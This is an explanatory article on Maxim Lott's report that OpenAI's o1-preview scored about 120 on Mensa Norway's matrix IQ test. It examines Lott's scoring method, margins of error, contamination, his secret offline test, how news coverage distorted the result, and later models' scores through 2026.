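# Maxim Lott's Report That OpenAI's o1 Scored About 120 on an IQ Test

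## How Lott gives IQ tests to AI models

In September 2024 the journalist Maxim Lott gave an IQ test to o1, a language model OpenAI had just released in preview, and reported a score of about 120. A person who scored 120 would be ahead of about nine people in ten. Lott used a free online test from Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of the society for people with very high IQ scores. The model answered 25 of the 35 questions correctly, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*.

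Lott is executive producer of Stossel TV, television journalist John Stossel's video outlet, and writes the Substack newsletter Maximum Truth, according to a Columbia Journalism Review profile of his earlier site, which tracks election betting odds. He also runs TrackingAI, a website that repeatedly puts the same questions to many AI models and publishes the results. Lott explains in *About TrackingAI* that the site began as a record of chatbots' political leanings and added IQ tests later.

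### The IQ scale and the Mensa Norway test

An IQ score compares a person with other people. Test makers set the population average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. A score of 120 is therefore one and a third standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, 9.12 percent of people score higher (Jaš, 2025, *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*), which puts 120 at roughly the 91st percentile. A score of 85 is at about the 16th percentile, and about one person in 740 scores above 145.

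Those last two numbers are the lowest and highest scores on Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*. The test has 35 matrix puzzles, each showing a grid of shapes with one missing and asking which of six options completes the pattern. Test-takers have 25 minutes. The puzzles get harder, but each is worth one point, and wrong answers aren't penalized, so guessing is always better than leaving a blank. In the solved example on the test's opening page, every shape is black and each row repeats a single shape, so only one option fits.

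The later puzzles are a good deal less obvious. A dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, explains the rule behind each of the 35. In question 3 of this collection, *visual iq test*, the rows hold circles, squares and triangles, and every row must have one shape with a cross, one with a dot and one left empty. The missing piece is therefore a triangle with whichever marking the bottom row still lacks. In question 20 the third picture in a row keeps only the lines that the first two do not share. Question 30 has a small arithmetic of its own: two dots make a square, a dot and a square cancel out, and two squares make a dot. (This is addition modulo three, with an empty space as 0, a dot as 1 and a square as 2.)

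Matrix questions require no specialised knowledge. Professional IQ tests also have sections on vocabulary and general information, where a language model trained on much of the internet has a large advantage. ChatGPT reached the maximum on two such sections, Similarities and Information, in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*. Matrix questions remove most of that advantage. But they also cover a much narrower range of abilities, and Mensa Norway tells visitors that its online test is no substitute for the ones that Mensa and licensed psychologists administer.

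The dataset is on a public website and gives the correct letter for every question. TrackingAI also publishes models' answers to the Mensa Norway questions. Any company that collects training data from the web may pick up this material unintentionally. Researchers use the term "contamination" for test questions or answers that appear in training data, which can raise a model's score without raising its ability. For this reason, Lott later added a second test whose questions have never been online.

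### From pictures to words

Lott first tried in early 2024, showing the models matrix puzzles as pictures. They all failed on several tests. But in some of its answers, GPT-4 had misread the picture and applied sound logic to the wrong shapes. In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), Lott asked how much of the failure came from poor reasoning and how much from misreading the pictures.

To separate the two, Lott described all 35 Mensa Norway puzzles in words, aiming for descriptions from which a clever blind person could, in theory, draw each puzzle accurately. Other researchers have since used much the same format. The matrix questions in Digital Twin Simulation's *Cognitive tests wave 1* describe the grid's layout first, including the question mark in the bottom-right cell, and give the options as short phrases such as "Plain circle, arrow pointing left".

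Question 35, the last on the Mensa Norway test, shows what a verbalised question demands. An anonymous transcript, *Llama 405b fp8 answer to Norway Mensa IQ Test #35*, records an attempt by Llama 405B, a large model from Meta, at a worded version of it. Whose wording the model received is unknown. The model's restatement of the puzzle, together with the rule in the Hugging Face dataset, gives this grid:

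| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | a V | a rectangle | an upside-down V with a line across the top |
| **Middle** | two upright lines with an upside-down V between them | a triangle pointing down | a triangle pointing down, with a line beneath it |
| **Bottom** | two horizontal lines | two diagonal lines that cross | ? |

The solution is that every cell is two simple drawings laid on top of each other, and each drawing repeats along a diagonal. Reading along the rows or down the columns doesn't reveal this pattern.

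The diagonal from the top left to the missing cell starts with a V, and the triangle in the centre is a V with a line closing the top, so the missing cell also contains a V. The other part of the missing figure comes from the diagonals that slope the other way. There are five, counting from the top-left corner, and the pattern repeats after three, so the fifth diagonal, which is just the missing cell, matches the second. The second diagonal holds the rectangle and the figure at middle left, which both have two upright sides. A V between two upright lines looks like the letter M, which is option D.

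Llama 405B did not find this rule, even though every shape had been described to it in words. It compared the shapes along each row, then the first and third shapes in each row, but never tried the diagonals. It wrote that option D had no "clear connection" to the rest, leaned towards F, and called the solution uncertain. This single attempt at one question is little evidence of how Llama would do on the whole test.

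The example also shows how much the wording of the description matters. Calling option D "a letter M" hides the two parts that the solver needs, while "two vertical lines with a V between them" already separates them. A human looking at the picture has to do that step alone, under a time limit. A verbalised question is therefore a somewhat different task from the original, probably easier in some places and harder in others (a person would find it hard to keep nine described shapes in order, for example). The scores that Lott reports still come from a scale built on people who saw the pictures.

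GPT-4 did too poorly to receive a score when the puzzles were pictures, but scored an IQ of 85 when they were put into words. Poor vision was clearly part of the problem, but a separate University of Southern California study, which tested 24 models on similar puzzles, suggests it was not the only cause. One of the researchers says in USC Viterbi's *Does ChatGPT Belong in Mensa?* (2024) that "many models still couldn't reason effectively" when the images were replaced with detailed text.

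TrackingAI now gives the test as text to verbal entries and as images to vision entries. Lott keeps the two kinds of entry separate even when the underlying model is the same. The disadvantage of working from images has since faded. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reports that by April 2026 a vision version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro shared the top score on the public test.

### Turning right answers into an IQ score

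GPT-4 averaged 13 right answers out of 35, and on Mensa Norway's scale 13 right answers give an IQ of 85. Lott noticed that around this point each further question adds 3 IQ points. Those two facts fix a straight line. Thirteen questions at 3 points each come to 39, and 85 minus 39 is 46, so a model with n right answers scores about

IQ = 46 + 3n.

The rule fits the other numbers that Lott and Mensa Norway have published. It gives 145, the top official score, for 33 right answers, and 151, the ceiling TrackingAI lists for this test, for a perfect 35. It gives 121 for o1's 25 right answers, close to Lott's reported figure of about 120.

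| Right answers | IQ by the rule | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | every answer wrong |
| 5.8 | 63.5 | average result of random guessing |
| 13 | 85 | lowest score that Mensa Norway gives |
| 18 | 100 | human average |
| 25 | 121 | o1 in September 2024 |
| 33 | 145 | highest score that Mensa Norway gives |
| 35 | 151 | ceiling on TrackingAI |

A few answers make a large difference to the score. Someone at the 91st percentile gets about seven more questions right than an average person. One more or one fewer right answer would have moved o1's score to 124 or 118.

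Scores at the bottom of the table need more care, because Mensa Norway gives no scores under 85. Every lower number is Lott's own extrapolation, and *AIs ranked by IQ* concedes that the method is not standard. A program that picks at random from the six options on each of the 35 questions gets about 5.8 right on average, which the rule converts to 63.5, the baseline Lott states. A model therefore only has to understand that the answer should be a letter, and supply one, to score about 63.5 on average, even though that number sounds like the score of a very weak reasoner. For low-scoring models, the distance from 63.5 is more informative than the distance from 100.

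Luck also affects the scores. A random guesser's result on 35 questions has a standard deviation of about 2.2 right answers, or between 6 and 7 IQ points. Lott gave every model the test twice and averaged the results, which reduces a guesser's standard deviation to just under 5 points. He also simulated a million random guessers and published the share of them that each model beat over the 70 questions. By that measure, an average of 68 or 70 is hard to distinguish from chance. GPT-4's average of 85 is easier to distinguish, because it represents 26 right answers out of 70, while guessing would give about 12.

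### The results of March 2024

Anthropic released Claude 3 while Lott was writing up the verbalised test. Claude 3 scored about 101 over two runs of the same worded questions, becoming the first model to pass 100 in Lott's tests. Under the scoring rule, that is an average of 18 or 19 right answers, compared with 13 for GPT-4. The best score rose from the 16th percentile of the human scale to just above the 50th.

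Random variation between two runs would not easily explain a gap of 16 points, though two runs are a small sample. Comparing the runs also can't rule out contamination, because both use the same public questions, and a model that had seen the answers in training would do well both times. TrackingAI's current method is steadier because its main chart normally averages up to seven of a model's most recent runs on each test.

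Claude 3's score was the mark to beat when o1 appeared six months later.

### What made o1 different

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of what people now call reasoning models. Developers train these language models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering.

An ordinary language model writes text one small piece at a time and spends about the same amount of computation on each piece. If it goes straight to "the answer is F", it has to find the rule with only the computation used for those few words. Writing out intermediate steps first gives the model more computation and lets it build on what it has already written. Researchers knew this well before o1, and users of GPT-4 could get better answers by asking for step-by-step reasoning. But GPT-4 had learned to write such steps mostly by imitating human text,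 in which people seldom write down their false starts.

OpenAI changed its training method for o1. The model attempts many problems, and reinforcement learning strengthens the chains of thought that lead to good answers. Helpful habits, such as checking a result or dropping a failed approach, become more common whether or not anyone wrote an example of them. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. The second finding was newer to the public, since until then the usual way to get a better model had been to train a larger one on more data.

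Matrix questions suit o1's way of working because the solver has to guess a rule, test it against the rows, and discard it if one cell does not fit. On question 35, Llama 405B stopped after two ideas, though a third or fourth attempt might have tested the diagonals. A model with o1's training is much more likely to keep going. o1-preview also had no pictures to misread. It accepted only text when it was released, so it could take the Mensa Norway test only as Lott's worded puzzles.

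## What o1 scored in September 2024 and how the number spread

### The trial

Lott tested o1-preview, although much of the coverage just says "o1". Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* describes o1-preview as an early version of a model due in the coming months, and o1-mini, which OpenAI released alongside it, as a faster, cheaper relative. The full o1 followed on December 5, according to an update to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

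Lott posted the result on X on September 14, two days after the release. In the post, reproduced in What's brewing in AI's *o1 has an IQ of ≈120*, he called the model "a BIG breakthrough in AI intelligence, if IQ tests say anything". He also admitted he was surprised, because there had been no public progress for six months. Earlier scores support his point about progress. Claude 3 had reached about 101 in March, and Pobuca's *ChatGPT O3 and the new ceiling of machine intelligence* gives 96 as the top score on the Mensa test in May.

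Lott's scoring rule converts o1's 25 right answers to an IQ of 121. Most of the well-known models scored far lower. The Indonesian technology site InfoKomputer puts Gemini Advanced, ChatGPT-4, Llama 3.1, Bing Copilot and Grok-2 between 80 and 90, or 11 to 15 right answers by the same rule. A Claude model came second on the offline test. What's brewing in AI calls it "Claude 3.5 Opus", but Anthropic had released no model of that name, so this must be a mistake for Claude 3 Opus or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

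Accounts of the trial give the result but not the number of runs. A whole number like 25 suggests a single run, though an average of two, which Lott used in March, can also be whole. Repeating the test was also harder with this model because ChatGPT subscribers could send o1-preview only 30 messages a week, according to InfoKomputer. At one question per message, a single subscription would not have covered one 35-question run in a week. Lott would have needed a second account, several questions per message, or OpenAI's paid developer interface. The calculations below assume one run.

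Some of the 25 right answers were probably lucky. If o1 solved 23 of the puzzles and guessed at random among the six options on the other 12, it would get about two of those right, for a total of 25. The model's explanations help distinguish solved puzzles from lucky guesses, because a lucky guess rarely comes with the correct rule. The Deep Dive reports that o1 gave detailed explanations and correctly identified a subtle pattern in one hard puzzle. Lott's write-up opened with the most difficult question o1 had solved, which the What's brewing in AI writer tried and failed to solve.

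### The margin of error

Thirty-five questions are a small sample of what a model can do. Suppose o1 has a 25-in-35 chance, or about 71 percent, of solving a typical question of this kind. The number it gets right on a fresh set of 35 will then vary from set to set, with a standard error of

√(35 × 0.714 × 0.286) ≈ 2.7 questions.

Each question is worth 3 IQ points, so this is about 8 points. One standard error either side of 121 gives a range of 113 to 129, or roughly the 81st to the 97th percentile of people. The usual 95 percent interval is about twice as wide, from 105 to 137. At the bottom of it, o1 beats a little over six people in ten, and at the top it beats 99 in 100. "Smarter than 9 out of 10 people", as The Deep Dive's headline has it, is a fair reading of the central estimate and says nothing about this spread. (A person who takes the test once has the same problem.)

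The formula treats all 35 questions as equally hard, but their difficulty varies, so a model's score should move less than 8 points if it retakes the same test. For example, a model might always solve the 20 easiest questions, have an even chance on each of the next 10, and never solve the last five. It would also average 25 correct answers, but only the middle 10 questions would add any randomness, so the standard error would be 1.6 questions, or about 5 points. An error of 5 points may therefore be more accurate for a rerun, while 8 is the better guide to how much o1's score would vary on new puzzles of the same kind. TrackingAI publishes scores without error margins, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*.

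The gap between two models' scores is noisier than either score, because both vary. If o1 and a weaker model each answer 35 questions once, the standard error of the gap is about 12 IQ points. The table shows how often two equally good models would have a gap of at least a given size by luck.

| Compared with o1's 121 | Score | Gap | Chance of such a gap between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, March 2024 | 101 | 20 | about 1 in 9 |
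| Best model in May 2024, per Pobuca | 96 | 25 | about 1 in 25 |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 85 | 36 | about 1 in 250 |

On the public test alone, o1 was clearly better than GPT-4 but only probably better than the best earlier Claude. This somewhat understates the odds that o1 was better, because all the models answered the same questions and Claude 3's score is an average of two runs.

Picking out the top model from a long list creates an opposite bias. If ten equally good models each took the test once and averaged 100, the best of them would score about 114 on average, purely by luck. o1 led the five models in InfoKomputer's list by 30 to 40 points, well beyond that 14-point gap. Lott also had a second test with different questions, which is a better safeguard than any of this arithmetic.

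### The offline test

The Deep Dive reports that Lott wrote the questions for the offline test. SupportPlan's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* credits the test to researchers at Lott's newsletter and says they designed it to match the Mensa test in difficulty. According to CryptoSlate, the test had 100 pattern questions by April 2025. If the September 2024 version was already that long, its standard error would be closer to 5 IQ points than to 8.

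All the models scored lower on the offline test than on Mensa Norway's public one, but o1 still had a large lead over the runner-up. Reports from the time don't give o1's offline score. The Deep Dive comes closest, using the results together to put the current IQ of AI between 100 and 120. The 120 probably comes from the public test, with the offline test pulling the estimate down towards 100. o1's 25 right answers and score of 120 both come from the public test.

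An IQ score also needs a comparison group. The offline test was meant to be as hard as the Mensa test, but descriptions of it don't mention any group of people who took it. Matching the difficulty by judgment alone is hard, and even a small misjudgment can shift the score by several points. Under the scoring rule, an average person gets 18 of the 35 Mensa questions right. If the same person would get only 15 of 35 right on Lott's test, a model that performed exactly like that person would have an IQ of 100 on the Mensa test and 91 on Lott's.

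Giving the offline test to a few hundred people would settle the matter, but every extra test-taker makes a leak more likely. TrackingAI was still withholding the questions in July 2026, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). This secrecy protects the test from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair or whether some have two defensible answers.

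### Contamination or a harder test

The drop from one test to the other has two obvious explanations. Contamination may have inflated the public scores, or the offline questions may simply be harder. In rough terms:

public score = ability + help from leaked answers

offline score = ability − extra difficulty

The drop is the help from contamination plus the effect of the extra difficulty, so we can't tell from one model's drop how much came from each. A 20-point drop could come entirely from contamination, entirely from difficulty, or from any mix of the two.

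Comparing two models is more informative. The extra difficulty is a property of the questions, so it should lower both models' scores by about the same amount and cancel out of the gap between them. What remains is

public lead − offline lead = o1's help from leaks − the other model's help from leaks.

The differences between models were "still pretty consistent" on the offline test, according to What's brewing in AI. If o1 had led by memorising Mensa Norway's answers, its lead should have shrunk sharply on these questions, which it had never seen. So o1 probably didn't benefit from leaked answers much more than its rivals did. The Deep Dive similarly concludes that the result points to a real advance in reasoning and not just to memorisation.

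This argument supports o1's lead over other models but not the score of 120 itself. If every model had picked up a similar amount of leaked material, all the public scores would be too high and the gaps between them would look the same. The cancellation is also only approximate, because harder questions can lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's. A model already near the guessing baseline of 63.5 has little room to fall. That would shrink o1's offline lead for reasons unrelated to leaks, so it is slightly more impressive that o1 kept a lead.

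In the most extreme version of the contamination explanation, o1 would get 18 answers right unaided, for an IQ of 100, and leaks would supply everything above that. To reach 25, it would need to remember about 14 of the 35 answers, rather than just seven, because it would have solved about half of those questions anyway. That is possible for a test whose answers are on public websites. But the older models were trained with the same internet available, and five of them scored between 80 and 90.

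Keeping the offline test's questions secret stops a model from recalling particular answers, but it doesn't prevent a subtler form of contamination, familiarity with the type of puzzle. Many matrix tests reuse a small set of rules, and a model trained on thousands of such puzzles would have learned which ones to try first. People also improve with practice on these tests, which test makers consider a problem because the scale assumes that the puzzles are new to the person. This familiarity matters if the score is taken as a measure of general reasoning, but not if the question is only whether o1 can solve matrix puzzles.

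### How the figure spread

Lott's post included the caveat "if IQ tests say anything" and linked to a longer analysis of both tests. Newsletters reported on the post within days, and their summaries differed mainly in how they treated the offline test.

Two of the early accounts mentioned the offline test. What's brewing in AI advised taking the score "with a grain of salt" because every model had done worse on the offline version, and noted that such tests cover a narrow set of logic and reasoning tasks. The Deep Dive also described the two tests separately, and was the only one of the two to report the range of 100 to 120. But its opening line said that o1 had "passed" the Norwegian Mensa test, which has no pass mark. If passing means qualifying for Mensa, which admits the top 2 percent, it requires a score of about 131. By Lott's rule that means 29 right answers, four more than o1 gave.

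*OpenAI "o1" model aces Mensa test*, in the Projects of AI newsletter, gave the score as "around 120" and omitted the offline test. Its readers would have had no reason to suspect that the score might depend on which questions the model got.

Two other outlets made a more serious mistake and merged the tests. According to The AI Pulse's *OpenAI’s “GPT-o1” Is Smarter Than Most Humans?!*, o1 solved 25 of 35 puzzles on a version of the Mensa test with new, unpublished problems. InfoKomputer likewise reported the 25 right answers and the IQ of 120, then explained that the test used new questions not yet on the internet. Lott did use unpublished questions, and o1 did get 25 out of 35, but on different tests. Combining them produced a result Lott never reported, a score of 120 with contamination ruled out. Lott used the offline test to show how far readers should trust the public score, but these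 accounts used it to make that score look more reliable than it was.

Another error was to call o1 the first AI model to surpass the average human IQ, since Claude 3 had already scored 101 in March. The AI Pulse made this claim, as did Projects of AI with the qualifier "potentially". Barmettler (2024) also made it, in *OpenAI o1's benchmark performance and the AGI question*. But Claude 3's score came from two runs and was well within the margin of error of 100, while o1's 121 was more than two and a half standard errors above 100. o1 was the first to beat the human average by more than luck would easily explain, at least on the public test. On the offline test, o1 was about average if its result was close to the bottom of The Deep Dive's range.

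The reported score also changed as it spread. Barmettler gave o1 an estimated IQ of 120 to 125 and put GPT-4 and comparable models at 96 to 98, well above the 85 that GPT-4 had averaged in March. These estimates make o1's score slightly higher and its lead over GPT-4 much smaller than in Lott's results. In an investment column from the same month, Lango (2024) gave the score as 124, which by Lott's rule would require 26 right answers. The column presented o1 as a sign that OpenAI was leading the race to artificial general intelligence and argued that Apple's shareholders would profit. The difference between 120 and 124 is trivial next to a standard error of 8 points, but it suggests that some of the people repeating the score were no longer working from the 25 right answers behind it.

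A separate claim about o1 and Mensa, easily confused with Lott's, began to circulate in early October. In the video *OpenAI: ‘We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning’*, the maker of Simple Bench, a reasoning test on which people outperform AI models, argued that o1 now qualified for Mensa because it does very well on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, whose results Mensa accepts. According to the video, this came 18 years earlier than forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected in 2020. The LSAT's reading and logic questions are written in ordinary prose, which suits a language model far better than matrix puzzles described in words. That is why o1 could meet Mensa's standard on the LSAT while falling about 10 points short of it on Mensa Norway's online test in the same few weeks.

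## How later models scored on the same two tests

TrackingAI has kept giving both tests to new models since o1. The next big jump in scores came in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, another reasoning model in the same series. It averaged 136 on the public test over seven runs, ahead of about 99 percent of people. On the offline test, it scored 116, ahead of about 86 percent.

The main results since o1 are:

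| Date | Public test | Offline test |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1, about 120 | o1 in the lead, score not reported |
| April 2025 | o3, 136 | o3, 116 |
| Late 2025 | Grok-4 Expert Mode, 136 | Grok-4 Expert Mode, 126 |
| Around the start of 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 147 | |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 150 | |
| July 2026 | | GPT-5.6, 136; Claude Fable 5, 130 |

No scores on either test have been found for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the latest known result is from July 2026.

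### The 20-point gap in o3's scores

CryptoSlate suggests that o3 may have done so much better on the public test because the test's format suits the model or because o3's training data included similar material. The article also gives both scores for several other entries, which helps in weighing these explanations.

| April 2025 | Public test | Offline test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
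| o1 Pro | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |
| o1 Pro, working from pictures | 86 | 97 | −11 |

If the offline test were harder by a fixed amount and leaked answers didn't raise any model's score, the gap in the last column would be about the same in every row. The choice of questions would still cause some variation, which repeated runs don't reduce. For o3 that error is about 8 points, assuming TrackingAI converts offline answers to IQ scores in roughly the same way as public ones. The gaps of 9, 15 and 20 could therefore all reflect a single difference in difficulty of about 15 points, but the other two gaps are harder to explain this way.

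GPT-4o scored 95 on the public test, which means it got 16 or 17 answers right. It scored 64 on the offline test, which is what random guessing would earn on the public test. The offline test may have few easy questions that a weaker model can answer, or GPT-4o may have remembered many of the public answers. Either way, o3 led GPT-4o by 41 points on the public test and by 52 on the offline test, so leaked answers don't explain its lead.

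The last row is stranger, because o1 Pro scored higher on the offline test than on Mensa's when it was given the questions as pictures. Mensa's drawings may be harder for a model to read than Lott's. Another possible reason is that the leaked material is mostly text, which would help a model given the questions in words more than one shown the original shapes. Whatever the cause, no single number describes how much harder the offline test is.

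If leaks didn't help Llama 4 Maverick, its 9-point gap roughly reflects the difference in difficulty between the two tests, and the other 11 of o3's 20 points came from contamination. But leaks may have helped Llama too, and 11 points is not much more than the margin of error. Contamination probably raised o3's public score somewhat, so 116 is the safer estimate of how it would do on unfamiliar questions.

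### How steady the averages are

When a model retakes the same questions, its score typically varies by about 5 IQ points, so an average of seven runs should vary by about 2. The scores for o3 were consistent with this. Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) put it at 135 on June 5, and a list that Mr Branding (2025) published eight days later put it at 133.

Other models' scores changed much more. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 127 in the first of those lists, 118 in the second, and 127 again in a July 1 article by Electronics360 (2025). o1 Pro fell from 122 in April to 102 in mid-June. A 20-point drop in a seven-run average is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. OpenAI may have changed the model behind the name, TrackingAI may have changed its procedure, or one of the lists may contain a mistake.

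The published descriptions of the procedure don't help much. CryptoSlate complains that TrackingAI reveals too little about its prompts and score conversion. In the prompt the article describes, a model must choose among four answers from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". Those answers would make no sense for a matrix question with six options, so the prompt presumably belongs to TrackingAI's political questionnaire.

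### The public test runs out of questions

The best public scores passed 140 around the start of 2026. Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.2 Pro scores 147 on Mensa Norway AI intelligence ranking* lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 147 and both GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro at 141. In April, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150, higher than 99.96 percent of people, and associated that score with Albert Einstein and Richard Feynman.

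Mensa Norway's own scores stop at 145, but Lott's rule gives 148 for 34 right answers and 151 for all 35. No single run can score 150, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 150 must be an average of several runs. A model that averages 150 over seven runs has missed only two or three of 245 questions.

Little evidence therefore supports the comparison with 99.96 percent of people. On a bell curve, about one person in 2,300 scores above 150, but Mensa Norway has never used these 35 puzzles to sort people that finely. A perfect score shows that the puzzles were too easy for the test-taker, but not by how much.

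The rankings also differ slightly for April. Voronoi's *The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) gives a top score of 145, shared by Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the vision version of GPT-5.4 Pro. Its chart may have left out the text version, or the rolling average may have changed. The difference between 145 and 150 is less than two questions per run.

Voronoi also observes that only a few points separate the leading models. Some of that closeness reflects similar ability, but much of it comes from the test's ceiling, because a model that already averages 145 can gain at most 6 points. Pulse calls the rise in the top score from 135 to 145 in a year "exponential growth", but the number of right answers rose from about 30 to 33. Mistakes fell from about five per run to two, which gives a better sense of the progress. The test can still separate weaker models, such as a Mistral model that scored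 97 in the same month.

### The offline test catches up

Once models were scoring close to the maximum on the public test, the offline test became more useful. IBTimes UK's *Grok-4 Hits 126 IQ and Challenges Gemini 3 Pro* reports that xAI's Grok-4 scored 126 offline in late 2025, ranking second to Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro. Aigazine's *Grok-4 Expert Mode scores 136 on AI IQ tests, beating top rivals* gives the same model 136 on the public Mensa test. o3 had the same public score in April, so the Mensa results showed no progress between the two models, even though Grok-4 scored 10 points higher than o3 offline.

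In July 2026, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, scored 136 on the offline test. According to ETtoday, they were the first models to score above 130 on it. Claude Fable 5 came next with 130, while GPT-5.6 Luna Max and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 117 and 123. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026), says only about 1 percent of people reach 130. On a bell curve, a little over 2 percent do, but under 1 percent reach 136, so the headline's claim that GPT-5.6 beats 99 percent of people follows from its score.

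GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the secret questions, the same score o3 had reached on the public ones 15 months earlier. Memorization may have raised o3's score, but it is much less likely to have raised GPT-5.6's.

The offline test is not completely private, however, because TrackingAI has to send the questions to an AI company's servers every time it tests one of that company's models. After two years of repeated runs, the companies have received these puzzles many times, even if they never train on them. CryptoSlate reports that TrackingAI does not rule out indirect exposure.

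Several versions of GPT-5.6 got the same score, which is also odd, because averages over several runs normally differ by a point or two even when the models are equally good. The tie would be less surprising if 136 were close to the offline test's maximum, or if all the versions failed the same few questions, perhaps because those questions are flawed. Neither ETtoday nor 凤凰网 gives the maximum, but if 136 is close to it, the offline test will soon have the same problem as the public one.

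### From words back to pictures

Lott began describing the puzzles in words because GPT-4 misread the pictures. More than a year later, most models still needed the help. These are public-test scores from Mr Branding's list of June 2025:

| Model | Text | Pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 133 | 86 | 47 |
| Gemini Pro | 124 | 96 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 118 | 80 | 38 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 118 | 97 | 21 |
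| Grok-3 Think | 111 | 62 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 63 | 28 |

The text version of o3 got about 29 questions right and the vision version about 13. This was one of the largest gaps on the test, although CryptoSlate had written in April that o3 could interpret images well enough to break the pattern of weak vision scores. Grok-3 Think and GPT-4o did no better than random guessing when given the questions as pictures.

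The same article suggests that training a model on images as well as text may make its reasoning less efficient. This explanation is doubtful where the text and vision entries use the same underlying model, because both then have the same training. A simpler explanation is that the model misreads the shapes. A solver who misreads even one cell of a matrix question will reject the correct rule because it doesn't seem to fit.

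By April 2026, the vision version of GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 145 on the public test, answering about 33 questions correctly from the pictures alone. In July, GPT-5.6's vision versions scored 136 on the offline test, the same as its text versions. About a year earlier, the best models had scored nearly 50 points lower with pictures than with text.

Giving models the picture removes one of the main objections to comparing them with people, since they get no help from the wording. The conditions still differ, because people work against the clock and models work at a very different speed.

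### Lott's forecasts

Lott made the first forecast in March 2024, based on the scores of Anthropic's models. Best of AI's *AIs ranked by IQ; AI passes 100 IQ for first time* (2024) reports that the first Claude scored 64, Claude 2 scored 18 points higher, and Claude 3 gained another 19 points to reach 101. Assuming that each new generation would also gain about 19 points, Lott projected roughly 120 for Claude 4 and 140 for Claude 5. He also estimated that an AI would answer every question correctly in four to ten years.

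Three models are not much to base a trend on, and the first scored at the level of random guessing, so the step from Claude 1 to Claude 2 is weak evidence of how much the models' reasoning had improved. The projection for Claude 4 was still very accurate. In June 2025, Claude 4 Opus scored 118 on the public test, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 118 or 127, depending on the list.

Claude 5 is harder to judge against Lott's projection because the July 2026 reports give only an offline score for Claude Fable 5. It scored 130, 10 points below the projection. But Lott based that projection on public-test scores, before the offline test existed, and models have usually scored higher on the public test. If the gap between its two scores were the same as Grok-4's, Fable 5 would score 140 on the public test, but nobody has reported its score on that test.

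The estimate of four to ten years was too cautious, at least for the public test. Its earliest date was March 2028, but in April 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro averaged within one question of a perfect score. According to Best of AI, Lott had also said that AI takeover would not be a realistic concern until a model could answer every question "without special accommodations". Describing the puzzles in words is such an accommodation. The vision version of GPT-5.4 Pro took the test without those descriptions and missed about two questions.

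In September 2024, after testing o1, Lott made a second forecast, which The Deep Dive quotes: he expected AIs to start "breaking 140 IQ in 2026". On the public test, this came true on time or a few weeks early. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and its Pro version scored 147. But the forecast was easier to fulfil on that test, because its questions may have been in the model's training data.

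The highest known score on the offline test was 136 in July 2026, 4 points short of 140. Offline scores had risen from 116 in the 15 months since o3, or about 4 points every three months. At that rate, a model would pass 140 around October, unless the test's maximum score is too low.

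## What other tests say about the IQ scores

A short puzzle test predicts how a person will do on other mental tasks because people who do well on one kind tend to do well on the rest, even when the tasks look unrelated, like solving puzzles and defining words. Without that pattern, a score on matrix questions would only measure skill at matrix questions. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman concluded from such correlations that one general ability, which psychologists call g, contributes to all these tasks.

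An early test gave reason to doubt that AI models follow the pattern. For the 2023 article in Scientific American, the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT five of the 11 parts of the Wechsler scale, the most common IQ test. Its verbal IQ was 155, higher than that of 99.9 percent of the 2,450 Americans whose results set the scale. Roivainen could not give ChatGPT the nonverbal parts, which require eyes and hands, but noted that people's verbal and overall scores are closely related, which would make ChatGPT very intelligent by human standards. Yet it failed a simple riddle that asked for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, replying that it needed more context to know which Sebastian this was.

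Inferring overall IQ from verbal IQ relies on a correlation measured in people. Lott's results a year later showed how badly that can go wrong, since GPT-4 scored only 85 on the verbalised matrix questions, 70 points below ChatGPT's verbal score. Suppose that verbal and matrix scores have a correlation of 0.7 in people. The difference between a person's two scores then has a standard deviation of

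15 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)) ≈ 11.6 points.

A 70-point gap is six times that. About one person in a billion would have a gap that large, but it was not unusual for a language model of that period.

We can check whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others, but a high correlation would not by itself show that the tests draw on a shared ability. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so their scores on any two tests will tend to rise together. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Comparing models from the same few months avoids most of this problem.

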